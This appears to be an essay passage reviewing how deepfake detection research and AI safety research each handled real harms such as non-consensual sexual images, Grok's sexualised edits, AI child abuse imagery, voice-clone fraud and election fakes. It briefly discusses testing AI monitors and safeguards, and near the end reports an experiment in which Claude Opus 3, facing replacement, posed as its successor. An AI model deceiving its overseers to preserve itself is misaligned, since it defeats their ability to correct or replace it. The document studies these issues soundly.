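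Forensic methods would transfer most easily to monitors, the programs that watch an AI model's actions and flag suspicious ones. As with forensic detectors, users need to know what share of bad actions a monitor catches at a given rate of false alarms. An independent body could plant misbehaviour among records of ordinary work and test monitors on records their developers had never seen. With each new model, it could repeat the StyleGAN3 experiment by testing existing monitors before anyone had adapted them. Planted misbehaviour might differ from the real kind, as forgeries made for contests differ from those that people circulate, so a good score would be only limited evidence that a monitor works in practice.

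Forensic researchers could borrow the practice of deciding in advance how to respond to a bad test result. Some AI developers' frameworks set a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Neither Luebke nor Christodorescu and colleagues mention a detection score below which NVIDIA would have withheld StyleGAN3. NVIDIA could still have released it if every detector had failed. Committing to such a threshold would have been easy in 2021, when the best detectors did well, and it would matter much more for a generator whose images they could not recognise.

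Forensic contests could also test the generators' safeguards, as the institutes' research agenda proposes. Testers would measure how often a generator produces a sexual image of a real person when asked, and how much effort it takes to get one. The results would apply only to the version tested. The agenda warns that even a little seemingly harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and anyone can further train a generator whose model is free to download.

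## The harms that arrived and what each field missed

The House Intelligence Committee's June 2019 hearing on deepfakes opened with an imagined fake of a candidate taking a bribe. Three months later, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the 7,964 that its publisher Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection software, had found the previous December. About 96% were pornographic, and everyone who appeared in the pornographic videos Deeptrace analysed was a woman.

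The researchers searched Google for websites dedicated to deepfake pornography, searched the ten most popular ordinary pornography sites for the word "deepfake", and went through YouTube channels that mostly published face swaps. The dedicated sites held 13,254 videos and the ordinary ones 802, leaving only 622 videos of other kinds. This method finds videos that people publish openly and label as deepfakes. It can't find a fake of a classmate that someone sends to a group chat, or a political fake whose maker wants viewers to believe it.

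Ajder and colleagues also reported that 99% of the women worked in entertainment. That figure is probably too high, because they looked up occupations in Wikidata, a public database that is good for identifying well-known people. Private women were already at risk. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to turn a photograph of any clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. They withdrew it within days, after a critical article brought in more users than their servers could handle, but other people kept copying and selling it.

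The findings reached people in AI policy immediately. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Danielle Citron, who had both testified in June, gave Deeptrace comments and quotations for the report. Citron described what fake sex videos do to women, while Clark recommended that governments improve how they measure AI progress. Cox reported the count in Vice and pointed out that people were using deepfakes mainly to harass women, even if political forgeries might come later. After September 2019, a lack of data can't explain why either field paid so little attention to this harm.

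### Sexual images in 2025 and 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of people, often to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time.

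The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, or 65%. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the estimate for children is based on roughly 100 sampled images. From sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. The estimate for all sexualised images is much more precise because it is based on thousands of sampled images.

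CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. It included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women, over nine days, and estimated a cautious minimum of 1.8 million. Neither figure is a count of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Some users edited pictures of themselves, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reported that CCDH had not examined the original photographs or determined whether anyone had consented. Even if only one in ten of the three million images showed a person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

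People could tell these images were synthetic without a detector because Grok had posted them. The failure was in the generator's safeguards. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people in pictures.

The most careful counts concern child abuse imagery. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, look at each item and judge it against criminal law. The table combines figures from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with its later count for the first half of 2026, reported in Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 2024 total and the still-image counts for 2024 and 2025 come from subtraction.

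| Period | Still images | Videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 | 7,007 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not in this count | |

(Pandey gives 4,512 still images for 2025, slightly fewer than the subtraction does.)

People usually quote the rise in videos in 2025, which was more than 260-fold, but the total rose by only about 14% because the number of still images fell by a third. IWF analysts had seen offenders move from images to video as free video generators became available. The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Still images then rose sharply in 2026, with more in six months than in all of 2025.

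Fewer figures exist for victims than for images. Children in Britain can use Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves blocked. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. The figures also cover only children who know about the service and are willing to use it.

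A survey avoids that problem by asking people directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. A survey still misses victims who have never found out, but it comes closest to measuring how common the harm is among adults.

### Fraud

In April 2019, DARPA or NIST employees could have read about voice-clone fraud only as a possibility or an allegation. One of the earliest alleged cases had happened the month before, when the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 after a call from what sounded like his German boss. Ajder and colleagues noted that nobody had released a recording proving the voice was synthetic.

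The best recent figures come from complaints that victims filed with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing.

Only a small part of the $893 million is clearly tied to cloned voices. Investment scams account for $632 million, but swindlers may use AI in these to write thousands of different conversations or to make a video of a celebrity recommending a fake fund. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss or supplier, accounts for $30 million, but chatbots write many of the messages. The FBI separately lists "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, and victims reported losing just over $5 million to these.

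These figures may be too low or too high. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never realise it was cloned, and the FBI suggests that many victims of investment scams don't know how far AI was involved. Bengio and colleagues add that embarrassment keeps people and companies from reporting fraud. But the FBI counts complaints that contain AI-related information, and a victim who blames AI may be wrong. One large case can also outweigh thousands of small ones. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million, five times the FBI's figure for all distress scams in 2025, after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic.

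### Elections

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) reviewed the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union and found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed a result. Deepfakes did circulate, including a video in Indonesia that recreated the dead dictator Suharto and automated calls to New Hampshire voters in a clone of Joe Biden's voice. In Slovakia, a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka had appeared in September 2023, during the media silence before the vote.

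Raza's finding is weaker evidence than the IWF's count, because nobody has a list of all the political deepfakes of 2024 or a measure of how many votes each one changed. Raza also sets a much higher bar for elections than for other harms, counting a sexual deepfake as soon as somebody makes it but a political deepfake only if it decided an election. That would be almost impossible to show for any single piece of propaganda. The finding also covers only video. Raza classifies the Slovak recording as audio, where political fakes may have mattered more.

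Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated, and that AI companies investigating influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the AI-generated content. They suggest this is because distributing content often costs more than making it. A better forgery does little for a government that has no audience for its propaganda, and a government that has one can mislead it by putting a false caption on a genuine clip.

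### Raza's count of detection research

To find out whether detection research had followed these harms, Raza classified 438 papers published between 2017 and 2025. Forty keyword queries to a database of scholarly papers returned 13,159 records. Raza removed papers that were off topic, rarely cited or in predatory journals, and kept those from major venues in machine learning, computer vision, signal processing and multimedia, along with preprints that had at least five citations.

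A program sorted the papers by threat. It searched each title and abstract for phrases, each worth between one and four points, and assigned the paper to the category with the most points. Raza classified 13 widely cited test sets under the same scheme:

| Threat | Papers | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 10 |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 3 |
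| Sexual images of private people, made by their peers | 1 | 0 |
| Fakes that spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0 |
| Live fakes, such as phone or video calls | 0 | 0 |
| No particular threat | 49 | – |

Excluding the last row, 276 of 389 papers (71%) were about public-figure video. The voice papers seem closer to the harm, but a grandmother on the telephone needs a warning within seconds. Nearly all of these papers study methods that score recordings after the fact, as in ASVspoof, where the attacker is trying to fool a bank's voice recogniser.

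The most important of Raza's three causes is that researchers inherit benchmarks. A paper that tests a new detector on FaceForensics++ has a familiar score and a list of earlier detectors to compare against, so reviewers can judge it quickly. Someone who wants to detect cloned voices on live calls has to build a dataset, justify a scoring method and find something to compare with before writing about the detector. A graduate student has good reason to choose the easier paper, and each such choice makes the old benchmark more standard.

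Ethical and legal limits also leave researchers with the least data on the harms with the most victims. Researchers can share thousands of face swaps of celebrities or paid actors, but they can't circulate a collection of fake nudes of real women, and possessing child abuse imagery is a crime. Recordings of scam calls belong to telephone companies and the police.

The third cause is attention. One fake video of a president leads to international headlines, a hearing and a call for research proposals, while the police or a charity report thousands of scam calls or fake nudes as one annual total. Raza argues that funders and workshop organisers respond to the single striking event.

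### How well the count holds up

Nobody checked a sample of the program's labels by hand. Raza defends this by noting that the program broke ties in favour of the rarer categories, which works against the paper's thesis. Raza also estimated that if every doubtful label were wrong, the share for public-figure video would fall to roughly half. But the program's confidence only measures how far one category's keywords outscored another's. If the keywords for public-figure video are too broad, the program will assign wrong labels with high confidence, and neither the tie-breaking rule nor the estimate would reveal the error.

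The test sets suggest that the category is too broad. In Raza's table, only two of the ten "public-figure" sets contain public figures or celebrities. Three use actors, including Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which hired them partly because a deepfake might target a private person. The table describes the other five only by the kind of face forgery they contain, and three of them are collections of still images. "Face manipulation" would be a more accurate name than "public-figure video".

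The change of name weakens one part of the argument, because a detector trained on face swaps of actors might also catch a face swap of a schoolteacher. Raza looked for papers that trained a detector on the standard face sets and tested it on NCII, live calls or messaging apps, and found none. It is therefore unknown whether such detectors would work there, and their poor results on unfamiliar fakes give little reason for optimism. The finding that almost nobody studied NCII directly does not depend on the name. Even if the program had missed 20 such papers for every one it found, they would make up about 5% of the 389.

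The choice of venues could also have excluded relevant work. Raza's list includes the main engineering journal on information forensics but no conference devoted to biometrics or forensics. Raza also acknowledges thin coverage of security and human-computer interaction conferences, where researchers are more likely to write about victims and platforms. The search terms omit face morphing and presentation attacks. The 438 papers are therefore a reasonable sample of mainstream machine learning research on deepfakes but a poor sample of work from the older communities.

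Raza's history has the same gap. It starts with the Reddit videos of late 2017, FaceForensics++ and Citron's law review article with Bobby Chesney. By then speech researchers had held two ASVspoof contests and DARPA had been funding image forensics for two years. The mismatch in the voice papers can't come from a threat model of 2017–2019, because the speech researchers had chosen their attacker by 2013. This supports Raza's point about inherited benchmarks but shows the inheritance is older. The starting point is also odd because the Reddit videos were themselves NCII, yet the new detection researchers studied the forgers' technique and left out the victims.

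Some of Raza's evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on research papers. Raza compares steady growth in research with the 260-fold rise in AI-generated abuse videos, but the IWF's total rose by only 14% that year. Raza also reports that IC3 complaints involving synthetic media grew more than tenfold, based on a label that the FBI supposedly introduced in 2022. But the FBI's comparison of complaints from people over 60 lists the AI data for 2023 and 2024 as not captured, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) describes the AI section of the 2025 report as IC3's first. It is therefore unclear how Raza could have measured a tenfold rise.

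Raza writes of thousands of victims of the 2024 South Korean school deepfakes, but a headline in the paper's reference list puts the education ministry's count at 799 students and 31 teachers. None of this changes the main conclusion that non-consensual intimate imagery is common and researchers have rarely studied its detection, but the figures don't show how fast the gap between the harm and the research is widening.

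### Did preparation deter the election threat?

Raza gives three reasons for rejecting the argument that widespread preparation prevented an election disaster. People, not detectors, caught the fakes that circulated: users and journalists identified the Suharto video, fact-checkers used context to flag the Slovak recording, and reporters and law enforcement traced the Biden calls. In their transparency reports for 2024, the large platforms don't describe using deepfake detectors on the scale that deterrence would have required. And nobody has published a record of detectors suppressing fakes that would otherwise have done serious damage.

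This answer is convincing for detectors but less so for preparation in general. Journalists who had been reading about deepfakes since 2018 may have been quicker to doubt the Suharto video, and a propagandist might avoid a tactic that every newsroom expects. Raza's evidence can't rule out this kind of deterrence, because a forgery that nobody made leaves no record. But if warnings limited the harm, most of the credit belongs to the people who publicised the threat, not to the 276 papers.

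Raza accepts that a political catastrophe could still come, perhaps in 2028, and argues only that the next researcher or dollar would do more good elsewhere, not that researchers should drop the subject. That seems right even if the election threat is serious, given that one paper in 389 dealt with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

### What the AI safety field missed

The AI safety field foresaw fraud better than sexual abuse. In 2018, Brundage and his co-authors expected software to mass-produce tailored deception, which is close to how the FBI described investment scams in 2025. But they did not discuss the harm to the women in the pornographic videos on Reddit.

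By 2026 the field's broadest document, the *International AI Safety Report*, gave such victims much more attention. Governments set up the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In its section on AI-generated content and criminal activity, Bengio and colleagues call deepfake pornography a particular concern and describe fake nudes in schools and abuse by intimate partners. They also recognise that some content harms people even when everyone knows it is synthetic, so detection alone is not enough.

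The section makes little use of forensic research, however. It briefly describes detectors as having limited effectiveness and doing much worse on real deepfakes than on benchmarks. It doesn't mention ASVspoof or any of the tests that NIST ran. A minister reading it would learn that detectors are unreliable, but not that governments already have ways to measure how unreliable each one is, or that some kinds, such as the differential detectors for passport photos, perform better than others on unfamiliar fakes.

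Bengio and colleagues also state in the present tense that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. Deeptrace reported the same figure in 2019. If theirs comes from that count, it predates the image and video generators behind most of the harms in the section, and it covers only the labelled videos that a small team could find with a search engine.

The section proposes labels, detectors, watermarks, logs of what a model has produced, limits on who can use it, and filters on its training data or output. All of these work before or at the moment someone sees the content, so none of them helps a woman who has just discovered a fake of herself and wants it removed.

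### Was it someone else's job?

The AI safety field's priorities can be defended. It had few researchers, and they tried to work on risks that were both severe and neglected. By 2018 DARPA was funding research on forged media, biometrics researchers had written standards, and newspapers were reporting widely on deepfakes, but hardly anyone was studying how to keep control of a highly capable AI system. One more researcher would probably have made more difference on that problem than in media forensics, and a mistake with such a system might be impossible to undo.

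Bengio and colleagues openly take a version of this position. They narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They say other bodies can assess those, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They kept synthetic content, although a nudifying app does not need a frontier model.

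The defence holds only if someone else was doing the work. Many researchers studied forged media, but most of them worked on faces in video or faked voices in banking. Raza's count suggests that detection research on NCII was at least as neglected as anything on the AI safety agenda. Someone who checked only whether "deepfakes" had enough researchers would have missed this. Deeptrace's count, on which Clark had commented, was a reason to look more closely.

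A further objection is that forensic researchers could not have done some of the work. They could test Grok's pictures but not install a filter in Grok. The companies that train the models control such safeguards, and any influence outsiders have over them comes through the pre-release tests that AI safety researchers promote. The IWF has asked companies to run tests like these to check whether their models can produce abuse imagery, and the British government plans to let designated bodies test for it.

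The defence therefore justifies leaving detectors to others, but not neglecting the safeguards in image generators. More attention to those safeguards from AI safety researchers would still have had limited effect, because offenders use models that they can download and alter, and much of the remedy for NCII lies with police, schools and websites. Some critics of arguments like Raza's go further and hold that these harms are social problems in which AI plays a minor part. Raza replies, persuasively, that fake nudes could not have spread through hundreds of Korean schools before image generators reached schoolchildren.

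### What the forensic researchers missed

Forensic researchers were late to study text, although much of the money was lost to scams conducted in text. The swindlers in the FBI's investment cases need a believable conversation more than a believable face. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people took a chatbot for a human 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation. Software may do better, but better detectors might not have helped much, because honest people also use chatbots to write their messages, so proof that a machine wrote a message is not proof of fraud.

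They also had little to say about scale. Forensic tests score detectors file by file, so the error rate is the same whether forgers make a hundred fakes or a million. But the number matters a great deal to victims and to the people who have to respond. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of the three million images that CCDH attributed to Grok, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Brundage and his co-authors had asked what turned out to be the better question, which was how much cheaper AI would make an attack.

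Remedies for victims were the largest omission. Services such as StopNCII and Report Remove use hashes rather than deepfake detectors. A hash is a short code calculated from an image. The victim submits the hash, and participating websites block any upload that matches it. Hany Farid, one of the founders of image forensics, helped develop PhotoDNA, which works in a similar way, but his field's contests never measured such tools.

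Hashes can find copies of a known image but not new fakes, which an app can make in seconds. According to the IWF, such apps can now produce a sexual video from any publicly available photograph. Raza proposes software that would use a few ordinary pictures of the victim to search a larger collection for her face, if possible on her own device. Biometrics researchers already know how to match a face from a few reference pictures, but they have usually done it for whoever runs the system, and here it would protect the person enrolled. A stalker could misuse the tool to look for sexual images of someone else, so it would need a good check on who is searching, which biometrics researchers also know how to build.

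The Korean fakes spread mainly through encrypted chats, where no central server can examine a picture. Raza suggests small detectors that run on the phone before the app encrypts the message. These would protect some children but also put a scanner on everyone's phone, and the paper says little about who would control it.

Forensic researchers also assumed that a person is behind every forgery. AI safety researchers had worried since the early 2000s about machines that deceive people for their own ends, and there is now some experimental evidence of this. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then let it learn that a newer model would replace it. It then posed as the newer model. A forensic tool could have confirmed that the message came from Claude, but it would not have detected the lie, because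 nobody had forged anything.

Forensic researchers have lost little so far by leaving this case out, because the experimenters had told that model to protect its goal and the harms of 2025 and 2026 all came from people using AI as a tool. The case may matter sooner in ordinary crime, where the IWF expects offenders to use AI agents to build and maintain websites for abuse imagery. DARPA's SemaFor program tried to work out whether the maker of a forgery meant harm, but an agent running a thousand conversations at once could produce a forgery that the person who started it never asked for or saw.
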